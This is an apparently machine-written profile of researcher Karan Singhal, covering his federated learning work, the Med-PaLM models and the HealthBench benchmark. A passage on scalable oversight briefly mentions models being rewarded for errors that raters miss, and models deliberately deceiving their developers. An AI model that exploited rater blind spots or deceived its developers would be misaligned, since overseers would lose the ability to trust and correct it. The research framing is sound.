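# Karan Singhal: from Google Research to head of health AI at OpenAI

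## Stanford and federated learning at Google, to 2022

Karan Singhal is a machine-learning researcher who leads the Health AI and AGI Benefits teams at OpenAI, according to *Karan Singhal*, a Foresight Institute profile in his own words. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) More than 230 million people a week ask OpenAI's ChatGPT health and wellness questions, Fierce Healthcare reports, and Singhal's team works on the quality of the answers. Before joining OpenAI, he spent about four and a half years at Google, first on ways to train models without collecting users' data and later on language models for medicine.

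A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce the model's error on example data, usually by gradient descent. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple functions. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and it can then answer questions and follow instructions. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on data from a particular task or person. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule used to compare models.

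### Stanford

Singhal holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from Stanford, according to The Org's *Karan Singhal*, an online career profile. In his first year there he co-founded Data Does Good, a short-lived start-up that turned people's personal data into donations to charities of their choice. According to Stackforce's *Karan Singhal*, a second profile that seems to reproduce his own résumé, the start-up planned to persuade consumers to share records of their device activity, then sell companies the insights. His later research at Google instead left such records on people's devices.

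In spring 2018, with the support of two student groups, Singhal and fellow undergraduates Shubhang Desai and Swetha Revanur launched a course they had designed, "AI for Social Good" (CS 21SI). Both career profiles call it Stanford's first AI ethics class. The Stanford Daily's *Classy classes* (2018) called it the first *student-initiated* course at Stanford on the ethical implications of AI. This narrower claim is safer because it allows for earlier courses by faculty.

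Desai told the newspaper that the course was "a social good class that uses AI to tackle social good problems," so "ethics class" is a loose label. The course page for its second year, Stanford's *CS21SI* (2019), lists mostly technical material: regression, support vector machines, several kinds of neural network, and weekly coding assignments. Lectures alternated with visiting speakers from fields such as healthcare and government. The course was also designed to cover the dangers of biased and insecure systems. Desai and Revanur told the newspaper about image software that had mislabelled Black men because its training data had too few pictures of people with darker skin.

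In an email to The Stanford Daily, the three instructors also predicted "the rapid automation of many of today's most common occupations", naming drivers, cashiers and "many doctors". They set no date, so the prediction is hard to judge.

In a February 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, Singhal said he had been convinced since his undergraduate days that AGI would probably arrive "within our lifetimes". He saw two ways to make that go better, working on safety or working on benefits, and healthcare seemed to him the most obvious benefit. He was recalling this years later, and he now runs a team with AGI in its name. The 2018 email mentions only automation, but it is consistent with his recollection.

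### Joining Google

Singhal spent the summer of 2018 as an intern at Google, where he used image-search data to build embeddings of words in several languages. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a film or a person, with similar things having similar lists. Pictures linked words across languages. A 2019 paper on the subject is the earliest entry in the online bibliography *Karan Singhal*. He joined Google full time in September of that year.

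Sources differ on his job title at Google. Stackforce lists him as "Research Engineer 3" at first, Senior Research Engineer from October 2021, Staff Research Engineer from April 2023, and Staff Research Scientist from December 2023, four months before he left. The Org gives the last title for the whole period, which is almost certainly a simplification. Google's own page, Google Research's *Karan Singhal*, gives Staff Research Engineer, which would fit the middle of 2023. Singhal signed a Google blog post in December 2021 as "Senior Software Engineer", which matches the seniority Stackforce gives for that date but is a different kind of post. According to all the dated records, he was an engineer when he did the work in this section.

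### Federated Reconstruction

Much of that work concerned federated learning, which trains a shared model on many users' devices without sending their raw data to a central server. The usual method, federated averaging, works in rounds. A server sends the current model to a sample of phones. Each phone trains the model a little further on its own data and returns the changed parameters, which the server then averages. A keyboard app can improve its word suggestions this way without uploading what users type.

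The method is a poor fit for models in which some parameters are specific to one person. Recommender systems are the standard example. Matrix factorization approximates a mostly empty table of ratings R, with a row for each user and a column for each film, as PQᵀ. Each row of P is a user's embedding, and each row of Q is a film's embedding. The predicted rating is the dot product of the user's embedding and the film's. Anyone who holds Q and a user's row of P can therefore work out that user's tastes, so a server that collects user embeddings gains much of the information that federated learning was supposed to keep from it.

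Earlier researchers had tried keeping each user's embedding on the phone from one round to the next. Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Federated Reconstruction* that this fails at scale. The server may pick 200 phones out of millions for a round, and a given phone usually takes part once at most. A stored embedding is out of date before the server picks that phone again. Worse, phones that never take part have no embedding, and they belong to more than 99% of users in a population of hundreds of millions.

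Federated Reconstruction gets round this by storing nothing between rounds. It splits the model into global parameters, which everyone shares, and local parameters, which each phone rebuilds whenever it needs them. For the film recommender, a round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current global parameters, the film embeddings Q, to each selected phone.
2. The phone freezes Q, sets its user embedding to random values, and adjusts that embedding by gradient descent until it fits one part of the user's ratings.
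3. The phone then freezes the user embedding and adjusts Q to fit the rest of the ratings.
4. The phone returns only its change to Q and can discard the user embedding. The server averages the changes, with more weight for phones that had more ratings, and starts the next round.

A simplified example uses embeddings of two numbers (the real experiment used 50). Suppose film A has the embedding (1, 0), film B has (0, 1) and film C has (0.5, 0.5), and a user has rated them 4, 1 and 3. The phone uses the ratings of A and B to reconstruct the user's embedding as (4, 1), which reproduces both ratings. For film C, this predicts a rating of 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, half a point too low. The phone then keeps the user's embedding fixed and adjusts film C's to (0.54, 0.51), which raises the prediction to 2.67. The server receives only the change to film C's embedding, (0.04, 0.01), and averages it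 with the changes from other phones.

Someone who took no part in training can still use the result. Their phone downloads Q, runs step 2 on whatever ratings it has, and saves the embedding for later.

The toy case also shows a limit on the privacy, because the nudge is exactly a hundredth of the user's embedding. A server that could inspect this one phone's update could work out the user's tastes up to scale. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the plain method offers no formal guarantee against leaks through the global updates, although they think it may weaken the attacks known at the time. For the most sensitive uses, they suggest adding secure aggregation, which lets the server see only a combined total, or differential privacy, which adds noise to the updates. Their method should suit differential privacy because fewer parameters leave the phone, so less noise is needed to cover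 them.

There is a reason to expect film embeddings trained this way to be better for newcomers, and it comes from meta-learning, or learning to learn. Write g for the global parameters and lᵢ for the local ones of user i. Training then looks for the g that minimizes

average over users i of errorᵢ(g, lᵢ), where lᵢ = rebuild(g, some of i's data)

and it measures the error on the user's remaining data. Each user is a small task of their own, and g does well only if a quick rebuild from it gives a good model. This is the structure of model-agnostic meta-learning, a 2017 technique for finding parameters from which a model can adapt to a new task in a few steps. The match is approximate. Changing g alters the error directly and also alters what the rebuild produces, and the phone ignores the second effect, because tracking it would take memory that grows with the square of the number of local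 parameters. Other researchers had found that such shortcuts cost little.

In the experiments, a single gradient step on the local parameters recovered most of the available accuracy. Singhal (2021) adds in *A Scalable Approach for Partially Local Federated Learning* that one step can be enough even with about a million local parameters.

### How well it worked

The team's main test used MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. To test on unseen users, they trained on 80% of the users and held others out entirely. Error is root-mean-square error in rating points, and accuracy is the share of predictions that round to the true rating.

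| Training method | Tested on | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | seen users | 0.923 | 43.2% |
| Centralized, user embeddings rebuilt | unseen users | 1.36 | 40.8% |
| Federated averaging | seen users | 0.939 | 41.5% |
| Federated averaging, user embeddings rebuilt | unseen users | 0.934 | 40.0% |
| Federated Reconstruction | unseen users | 0.907 | 43.3% |

In his blog post, Singhal compares an error of 0.907 with errors of 0.934 and 1.36. The 1.36 comes from a model whose film embeddings were not trained for rebuilding user embeddings. Its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.53 over 500 repeated samples of 50 users, and for some users the rebuilt embedding was no better than a random one. Accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, so the higher error probably comes from a minority of very bad predictions rather than from the typical prediction being that much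 worse.

Federated Reconstruction's error is about 3% lower than that of federated averaging, its closest rival. More tellingly, it did about as well for new users as an ordinary centralized recommender did for users it already knew, and without collecting anyone's ratings. The centralized recommender scored 0.923, but the two methods were tested on different ratings, so the small difference between their scores means little.

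The team also tried next-word prediction on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. The model had no parameters that naturally belonged to one user, so they added 500 embeddings for words outside its fixed vocabulary, which each device could fit to its owner's slang or jargon. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, accuracy rose from 24.3% for a standard federated model to 29.6%. Fine-tuning the global parameters on each device as well raised it to 30.7%, about the same as the 30.8% that full fine-tuning gave a wholly shared model. The blog post gives 30.7% as the result for Federated Reconstruction without mentioning the extra fine-tuning. The small vocabulary also favours the method, since it covers only 49.2% of the words in the data and leaves the rest to be represented by the personal embeddings. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the gain shrinks to one percentage point, from 26.7%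 to 27.7%.

Google then put the method into Gboard, its mobile keyboard, which has hundreds of millions of users. Gboard used it to suggest GIFs and stickers, applying matrix factorization to records of which users had shared which items. Many users had shared very few, so the team dropped contributions from phones with too little data and let the remaining phones use the same examples for both halves of a round. Click-through on the suggestions rose by 29.3%. Singhal and colleagues don't give the earlier click-through rate or describe the system they compared against, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The firmer result is that the method ran at this scale, because approaches that store local parameters between rounds could not have served most of those users. Singhal was first of six authors on the paper, and three other colleagues, Wei Li, Matt Newton and Yang Lu, worked on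 the deployment.

### Unseen users and reliability

A paper at ICLR 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, also examined how a model performs for people outside its training data. Singhal was the last of its four authors; the first, Honglin Yuan, was a Stanford researcher who did the work while at Google. In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier studies had failed to separate two drops in performance. A model usually does worse on new data from the users it trained on than on the training data itself, which they called the out-of-sample gap. It may do worse still on users who took no part in training, and this further drop is the participation gap. To measure both, they held back all the data from some users and part of the data from everyone else.

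Under federated training, Yuan and colleagues found a participation gap of 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points of accuracy in all six of their tasks. In five of the six, it was smaller than the out-of-sample gap, often much smaller. On CIFAR-100, a set of labelled photographs, accuracy was 99.8% on training data, 57.2% on new data from the same users and 54.2% on new users. CIFAR-100 has no real users, so researchers have to assign its pictures to simulated ones. The participation gap nearly vanished when Yuan and colleagues divided the pictures by label, and it returned when they grouped pictures that looked alike. The CIFAR-100 gap, the largest they report, therefore depends partly on how they constructed the users. Their handwriting data came already divided by writer, so it does not have this problem, and it showed gaps of 0.7 and 0.9 points.

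One practical finding was that, with the total amount of training data fixed, a model did better when the examples came from more users, with fewer from each. Later papers still use the paper's terms. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) builds its theory on the same division and cites the paper for it, and *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) proves separate results for the two gaps.

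Singhal had a narrower part in the other notable paper of 2022, *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which had 26 authors at Google and Oxford. *Plex* proposes that a reliable model should represent its own uncertainty, perform well on unfamiliar data and adapt quickly from few examples, all without special tuning for each job. The team tested for this with 10 types of task over 40 datasets. Plex was a pair of modified models, one for images and one for text. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022), in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, describe the main changes as an efficient way of combining several submodels' predictions and a new final layer that better represents uncertainty.

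According to the paper's list of contributions, Singhal set up and ran the image experiments on subpopulation shift, where a model is tested on only some of the groups in its training data, or on groups that were rare there. This is closely related to the participation gap, and Tran and colleagues cite the earlier paper when they define subpopulation shift. Singhal also ran the ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see which ones matter. ML Anthology's *Singhal, Karan* lists Plex as a workshop paper, a lighter form of publication than the main-conference papers on federated learning.

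Some of the Plex tests were already medical. In one, the team trained models on retina scans from patients in the United States and tested them on scans from India, taken with different equipment. In another, a model could pass doubtful cases to a human expert instead of answering. Singhal turned to medicine full time in 2022.

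## Med-PaLM and medical language models at Google, 2022 to 2024

Most medical AI systems in 2022 did a single job, such as classifying an image or predicting one number from a patient's data. Singhal thought LLMs could do far more and that few people in clinical AI had noticed, a gap he called a "capability overhang" in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He moved into medicine shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wanted to persuade the clinical AI world that LLMs could work in medicine, and to do the safety and reliability research that would make them trustworthy there.

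This is a recollection from 2026, when the case for LLMs was much easier to make. But his team's first paper on the subject, from December 2022, opens with the same complaint that AI models for medicine had "largely failed to fully utilize language". The paper introduced Med-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM language model adapted for medical questions.

### Who led the project

Two members of the team have biographies that name them as its leader. Google's page on Singhal credits him with "co-proposing and leading the Brain Moonshot behind Med-PaLM". (Google Brain was one of the company's AI research groups, and a moonshot is an unusually ambitious project.) *Vivek Natarajan*, an undated profile from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, names Natarajan as the leader of the same moonshot.

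Bloomberg's *Google's AI for Medicine Shows Clinical Answers More Than 90% Accurate* (2023) traces the work to a February 2022 conversation between Natarajan and another Google researcher, Alan Karthikesalingam, that lasted hours and continued into dinner. By the end of the evening, Natarajan had drafted a document on what LLMs might do in healthcare. The article does not mention Singhal in this part of its account.

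The author list is probably the best guide to who led the work. The preprint has 30 authors and marks the first three, Singhal, Shekoofeh Azizi and Tao Tu, as equal contributors. It lists Karthikesalingam and Natarajan last and marks them as sharing leadership equally. First authors in this field usually do most of the hands-on research, and last authors usually supervise it. Both biographies can therefore be roughly true, and "co-led" is a safer description of Singhal's role than "led". In Google Research's *Shekoofeh Azizi*, Azizi also calls herself one of the research leads behind the Med-PaLM series. She is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and works mainly on cancer.

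Natarajan came to Google from Facebook AI Research, where he worked on digital assistants. His research at Google also contributed to a breast cancer detection system and a tool for identifying skin conditions. The Harvard profile lists him as a research scientist at Google Health AI.

### MultiMedQA and the exam score

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), Singhal, Azizi and colleagues first assembled MultiMedQA, a benchmark that combines six existing sets of medical questions with a new one, HealthSearchQA. The sizes below are for the test questions, and the figure for HealthSearchQA comes from the version that Nature published in July 2023.

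| Question set | Source of the questions | Number | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam style | 1,273 | Multiple choice |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | about 6,100 | Multiple choice |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research papers | 500 | Yes, no or maybe |
| MMLU clinical topics | Exams in six subjects, such as anatomy | 1,089 | Multiple choice |
| LiveQA | Public enquiries to the US National Library of Medicine | 104 | Written |
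| MedicationQA | Consumer questions about drugs | 674 | Written |
| HealthSearchQA | Common health searches | 3,173 | Written |

In a typical MedQA question, a 65-year-old man has stiff limbs, a shuffling gait and a tremor at rest. An antiviral drug relieves his symptoms, and the test-taker must identify the drug. The symptoms suggest Parkinson's disease, and the right answer is amantadine, an antiviral that also helps with Parkinson's. Levodopa is a common treatment for the disease, but it is not an antiviral.

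The team tested PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, a version that Google had fine-tuned to follow many kinds of instructions. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Flan-PaLM answered 60.3% of the MedQA questions correctly. Asking it to reason step by step made no difference. Having it do so 11 times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, raised the score to 67.6%.

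The previous best was 50.3%, by PubMedGPT, a model trained only on biomedical text. PubMedGPT had 2.7 billion parameters. Flan-PaLM had 200 times as many, and size seems to explain much of the difference in scores. PaLM, which was not tuned for medicine, scored 25.7% with 8 billion parameters, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored 40.9% with 62 billion parameters and 58.9% with 540 billion.

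The famous score belongs to Flan-PaLM, although the project's website, Google Research's *Med-PaLM*, attributes it to Med-PaLM. In its next paper, the team reported 67.2% for Med-PaLM, which suggests that the medical tuning did not improve exam performance. Neither model passed the actual licensing exam. In a May 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Google's Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM2 with Vivek Natarajan*, Natarajan put the usual pass mark at about 60% and stressed that the team had used representative questions, not the exam itself. On a harder version of MedQA with five options per question, Flan-PaLM scored 62.0%.

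The team also tried letting the model abstain, citing *Plex*, Singhal's earlier work on reliability. They sampled 41 answers to each question and counted how many agreed. When Flan-PaLM withheld its answer to the 45% of questions with the least agreement, its accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. Low agreement was therefore a useful, if crude, sign that the model might be wrong.

### Instruction prompt tuning

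Flan-PaLM did much worse at writing answers to ordinary people's questions than it did on exams. Fine-tuning all 540 billion parameters would have been expensive, and good answers by clinicians were scarce, so the team devised a cheaper method called instruction prompt tuning.

An LLM turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into an embedding of *e* numbers. Instruction prompt tuning places *p* extra embeddings in front of every input. They begin as random numbers and correspond to no actual words. After them come an ordinary written prompt, with instructions and examples, and then the question. Training freezes the whole language model and adjusts only the *p* × *e* numbers in this block. If S is the block, the aim is to minimize

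average over examples of −log P(clinician's answer | S, written prompt, question)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. In other words, training looks for a prefix that makes the model more likely to write what a clinician wrote. Singhal's federated learning work had also frozen most of a model while fitting a small part of it, but there the small part belonged to one user. Here, all the medical tasks share it.

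Five clinicians in the US and the UK wrote the example answers. They discarded questions they could not answer ideally, for instance because nobody knew the relevant facts. The Nature version of *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reports using 65 examples, while the preprint reported 40. Med-PaLM is Flan-PaLM with the learned prefix.

### How clinicians rated the answers

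The team then had Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians answer 140 consumer questions not used for tuning. A separate panel of nine clinicians in the US, the UK and India rated the answers without knowing their source. Five people in India with no medical background judged whether the answers were helpful.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
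| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| omitted important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contained incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| lay raters found helpful | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Tuning on a few dozen examples greatly improved the ratings for consensus, harm and omissions. But the near-tie with clinicians on harm is weaker evidence than it looks. Raters judged about eight answers in each group potentially harmful, and with a sample this size the true rate for either group could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. Only one person rated each answer, and the team took the harm scale from a system for reporting healthcare incidents, so they did not assume it was valid for written advice.

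Med-PaLM gave answers with incorrect or inappropriate content more often than the model it came from. About 26 of its answers had such content, compared with two of the clinicians'. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning made the answers more detailed, so they left out less but had more room for mistakes. In one of their examples, a clinician was asked whether stress causes nosebleeds and gave a short explanation involving blood pressure. Med-PaLM's answer was several times longer and repeated a point about clotting.

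Singhal and his coauthors conclude in their abstract that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians". They also list several things the benchmark leaves out. All the questions were in English, and the multiple-choice questions included an organized summary of the case, whereas a doctor has to get the relevant facts from the patient.

### Med-PaLM 2

Google announced a successor in March 2023, less than three months after the preprint. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes three changes.

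The base model was now PaLM 2, Google's newer LLM. The team dropped the learned prefix and fine-tuned the model itself on 193,000 exam questions and 64 consumer questions with written answers. They gave the consumer questions a quarter of the weight in training because the exam questions would otherwise have dominated it.

The other change was a prompting method called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 explanations and answers, as in self-consistency. It then receives all 11 along with the question and writes a new answer, so it can use a good argument from an attempt that reached the wrong conclusion. It repeats this second stage 33 times, and the most common answer is final. Because each question takes 44 passes through the model, the team did not use the method for written answers, to limit computation. On MedQA, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% with a plain prompt, 83.7% with self-consistency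 and 85.4% with ensemble refinement.

Med-PaLM 2's headline score of 86.5% came from a version fine-tuned only on MedQA questions. The version whose written answers physicians judged scored 85.4%. The difference is small, but citing 86.5% alongside the physicians' verdicts combines results from two models. Memorization probably didn't inflate the result by much, since only 12 of the 1,273 questions shared a long passage with PaLM 2's training data.

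Physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's written answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers from other physicians. They preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine criteria, including reasoning and likelihood of harm, and judged that its answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. The human answers again did better on the remaining criterion, inaccurate or irrelevant content.

I-don't-know-the-patient questions of this kind favour a thorough writer.

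On a smaller set of 140 questions, the median answer was 794 characters long for Med-PaLM 2 and about 338 for the physicians, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model. The physicians could take as long as they liked and look things up, but they had no particular patient in mind and no examples of what the raters would value, whereas Med-PaLM 2 had trained on such examples. When physician raters judged answers to the 140 questions one at a time instead of in pairs, they found Med-PaLM 2's answers broadly comparable to the physicians'.

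The team also wrote 240 adversarial questions, meant to draw out harmful or biased answers on subjects such as suicide, misinformation and unequal access to care. Physicians judged 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to carry a low risk of harm, up from 79.4% for Med-PaLM. No physicians answered the questions themselves, so there is no human baseline.

A later version of the paper, whose abstract appears on Azizi's Google page, adds a pilot study with real-world medical questions. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, but preferred other specialists' answers overall. This result is more informative than the finding on eight of nine criteria, because it shows which physicians the model could match.

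### Release and criticism

By July 2023, the Mayo Clinic, a US research hospital, was piloting Med-PaLM 2. Greg Corrado, a senior research director at Google and a co-author of both papers, said he would not yet want such technology in his own "family's health care journey" (Fortune, 2023). Google later used Med-PaLM 2 as one of the models behind MedLM, a family of healthcare models that it offered to Google Cloud customers.

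Press coverage was divided. Even a single Bloomberg story ran under two conflicting headlines, one about answers "more than 90% accurate" and, according to KFF Health News' *AI Researchers Say Google's Med-PaLM Product Not Ready For Patients*, another about Med-PaLM not being ready for patients. The second is closer to the paper's findings. The 90% figure seems to be the answers' 92.6% rate of agreement with consensus, but nearly a fifth of the same answers contained something incorrect or inappropriate.

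Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* objected that success on a multiple-choice test might not carry over to real cases. It cited Watson, IBM's health AI project, which had cost millions of dollars and proved impractical. Natarajan largely agreed about the exams, telling The Cognitive Revolution that the licensing questions had been good for publicity but did not necessarily indicate usefulness in practice. The change from Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM supports him, since the written answers improved greatly while the exam score did not change. HealthBench, which Singhal later helped create at OpenAI, uses realistic conversations instead of exam questions.

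Another problem was that Med-PaLM was not available to the public. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* leaves it out of its tests for this reason, and outsiders had to rely heavily on Google's own evaluations. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) still lists limited transparency and the difficulty of tracing answers to their sources among Med-PaLM 2's weaknesses.

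### Med-PaLM M and AMIE

Singhal had a smaller part in two further projects. Med-PaLM M extended the approach from text to medical images and genomic data, using one set of parameters for 14 kinds of task. Tu and Azizi were equal first authors, and Singhal was listed fourth from last, outside the positions that mark leadership. In a comparison on 246 chest X-rays, clinicians preferred the model's reports to radiologists' reports in up to 40.5% of cases, a good result for an early model.

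The Med-PaLM tests allowed only one reply, a limitation the Med-PaLM 2 paper acknowledged. Whether a symptom is worrying often depends on the person's history, so the best reply may be a question. Google addressed this gap with AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, which it trained on simulated consultations with automated feedback. In a randomized study of 159 scenarios, actors playing patients held text conversations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and its diagnoses were more accurate. Text chat probably favoured the model, since the physicians were not used to it.

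In a companion study, clinicians and AMIE listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each of 302 difficult published cases. Clinicians included the right one 44.4% of the time with search engines and 51.7% with AMIE. AMIE alone included it 59.1% of the time, so the clinicians evidently passed over some of its correct suggestions. Nature published both AMIE papers in 2025, after Singhal had left Google. He is a co-author of each, but not the first or last author.

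### The challenge from general models

The Med-PaLM 2 paper reports that a general-purpose model nearly matched Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA, an awkward result for anyone building specialist medical models. GPT-4-base, an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 86.1% with no medical tuning and a plain prompt of five examples. Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% with the same kind of prompt, and reached 86.5% only with ensemble refinement and tuning on exam questions alone.

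Natarajan based his argument for specialization on written answers, saying in 2023 that medical fine-tuning had produced "almost a 9x improvement" over plain PaLM 2 in physicians' ratings of the model's reasoning. The benefit is real, but the tuning used only a few dozen written answers, and a developer could train a general model on similar examples.

Other models have since surpassed these exam scores. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 2024 review, put GPT-4 above 90% on MedQA. In Business Insider's *OpenAI's Karan Singhal on How He's Driving ChatGPT Health Advancements* (2026), Singhal said that Google had since cut its investment in Med-PaLM because AI developers favour general-purpose models. He was working for a competitor by then, but his own team's figures from 2023 also supported this preference.

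## The move to OpenAI, HealthBench and the Kenyan clinic study, 2024 to 2025

Singhal moved from Google to OpenAI in April 2024, according to The Org and Stackforce. Stackforce also reproduces what seems to be his own announcement: "I've joined OpenAI and am hiring researchers and engineers". Business Insider reports that he joined in the middle of the year, when GPT-4o was the company's flagship model. April is the better date, because Stackforce lists it as both the end of his last job at Google and the start of his new one, and the Business Insider date could easily be a journalist's rounding.

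Singhal's homepage lists three aims for his team: making medical expertise available to everyone, using health as a testbed for AI safety research, and learning how to deploy AI where the stakes are high. His newer Foresight Institute profile keeps the first aim but replaces the testbed with a more general aim of making models "broadly and persistently beneficial to humanity".

### Health as a testbed for safety

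The testbed idea was part of why he joined OpenAI. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that around 2024 much of the most ambitious safety research used "toy settings" or maths problems. He thought the research would be better if the problem mattered in its own right, because researchers would get more concrete feedback and have a short-term incentive to do the work.

His main example is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Medicine already has a mild version of this problem. Models outperform physicians at some narrow tasks, yet OpenAI relies on physicians to judge the models' answers and uses those judgments in training. If a physician misses a subtle error, training can reward the model for making it.

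Singhal divides the problem in two. "Rater scaling" means getting better judgments from people, for instance by having an AI help them criticize an answer. "Value oversight" means using a lot of computation to train a model to hold certain values, once developers know what those values are. He is fairly hopeful about the second part because criticizing an answer seems easier than writing a good one, so a model can monitor even its own work quite well. He doesn't think anyone fully understands whether this will hold when a weaker model supervises a much stronger one.

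The idea also shaped the team's hiring. In its job advert *Researcher, Health AI*, OpenAI sought people to apply general alignment methods, including scalable oversight, test them on health data and build reusable software for them.

It would count against the argument if methods developed on health questions failed to carry over to other work, such as long coding tasks, or if the failures safety researchers worry about most, such as a model deliberately deceiving its developers, hardly ever came up in medical conversations. The feedback might also be too noisy to learn much from if physicians often disagree about what a good answer is. Singhal says that recent progress on oversight looks like "humdrum post-training", the ordinary training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, and a special testbed matters less if that training is enough.

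The team's two main papers from 2025 don't settle this, because they measure how well models perform in health and don't test whether an alignment method transfers. They do contain a good deal of evidence about physicians' disagreements.

### How HealthBench works

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Rahul Arora is the first of its twelve authors and Singhal is the last. Arora joined OpenAI in November 2023, before Singhal, and is on the faculty of the University of Calgary. He had co-founded a digital health company and led a research group that studied infection and immunity. The second author, Jason Wei, had worked on Med-PaLM at Google. Johannes Heidecke, the second-to-last author, also worked on the Kenyan study, as did Rebecca Soskin Hicks, Preston Bowman and Michael Sharman.

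According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build HealthBench. Its conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Some come from people trying to make a model fail and others are synthetic, so they imitate real use rather than record it. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergencies and handling uncertainty. The largest theme is global health, which tests whether a model adjusts to local diseases and access to care.

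The physicians wrote criteria for grading answers in particular conversations, rather than general rules for good medical answers. Singhal objects to relying on general rules because a principle such as "do no harm" doesn't determine what a model should do in most situations. There are 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things an answer should not do.

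Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever. The criteria below are invented, but the scoring works the same way.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help now | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that fever is more dangerous at this age | +6 | Yes |
| Asks how the baby is feeding and breathing | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes |
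| Suggests giving aspirin | −9 | No |

This answer earns 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 of a possible 25 points, or 80%. If it had also suggested aspirin, it would have scored 11, or 44%. A bad enough answer can score below zero. Another model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers against each criterion, since physicians could not check tens of thousands of criteria for every new model.

OpenAI also released two subsets of HealthBench. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed were right for the conversation. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that models from several companies handled badly. Singhal says the full benchmark is meant to be meaningful, the Consensus subset trustworthy and the Hard subset challenging.

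### Scores and reliability

When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 at 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52%. Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI later published the following results for its own models, including GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
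| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

The HealthBench Hard scores somewhat exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI chose those conversations because existing models did badly on them, so a new model could gain a little just by failing on different ones. HealthBench Consensus understates the improvement because even GPT-4o scores near the top. The error rate on urgent cases may be a more useful sign of progress. By OpenAI's figures, it fell from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 0.4% for GPT-5.

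The newest scores are hard to compare with these. LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a page that tracks results, lists three scores between 55.8% and 57.0%, the highest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026. They are adjusted for length, because a long answer has more chances to meet criteria. Before the adjustment, the preview scored 55.6%, well below GPT-5's 67.2%. Shorter answers, which averaged 1,764 characters, or a change in the test set-up seem likelier explanations than the newer model being that much worse at medicine.

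HealthBench also reports worst-of-N, the lowest score a model gets when it answers the same question N times, because an average can hide occasional bad answers and most people ask a health question only once. If three answers to the parent's question score 80%, 76% and 44%, their average is 67% and their worst-of-3 is 44%. Worst-of-N can only stay level or fall as N grows, so a comparison between models needs the same N.

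Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that older measures of reliability no longer work well. Researchers used to check whether the probability a model gave to "A" in a multiple-choice test matched how often "A" was right. But newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a useful medical answer is rarely a single letter. Sampling a model's answers repeatedly avoids both problems.

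TechRound reports that with 16 answers per question, the worst score could be a third below the average. Singhal says that o3's worst performance was still far better than GPT-4o's best. This is plausible, since a third below o3's average of 60% is 40% and GPT-4o averaged 32%, but the averages don't show how good GPT-4o's best answers were.

### How far to trust the grader

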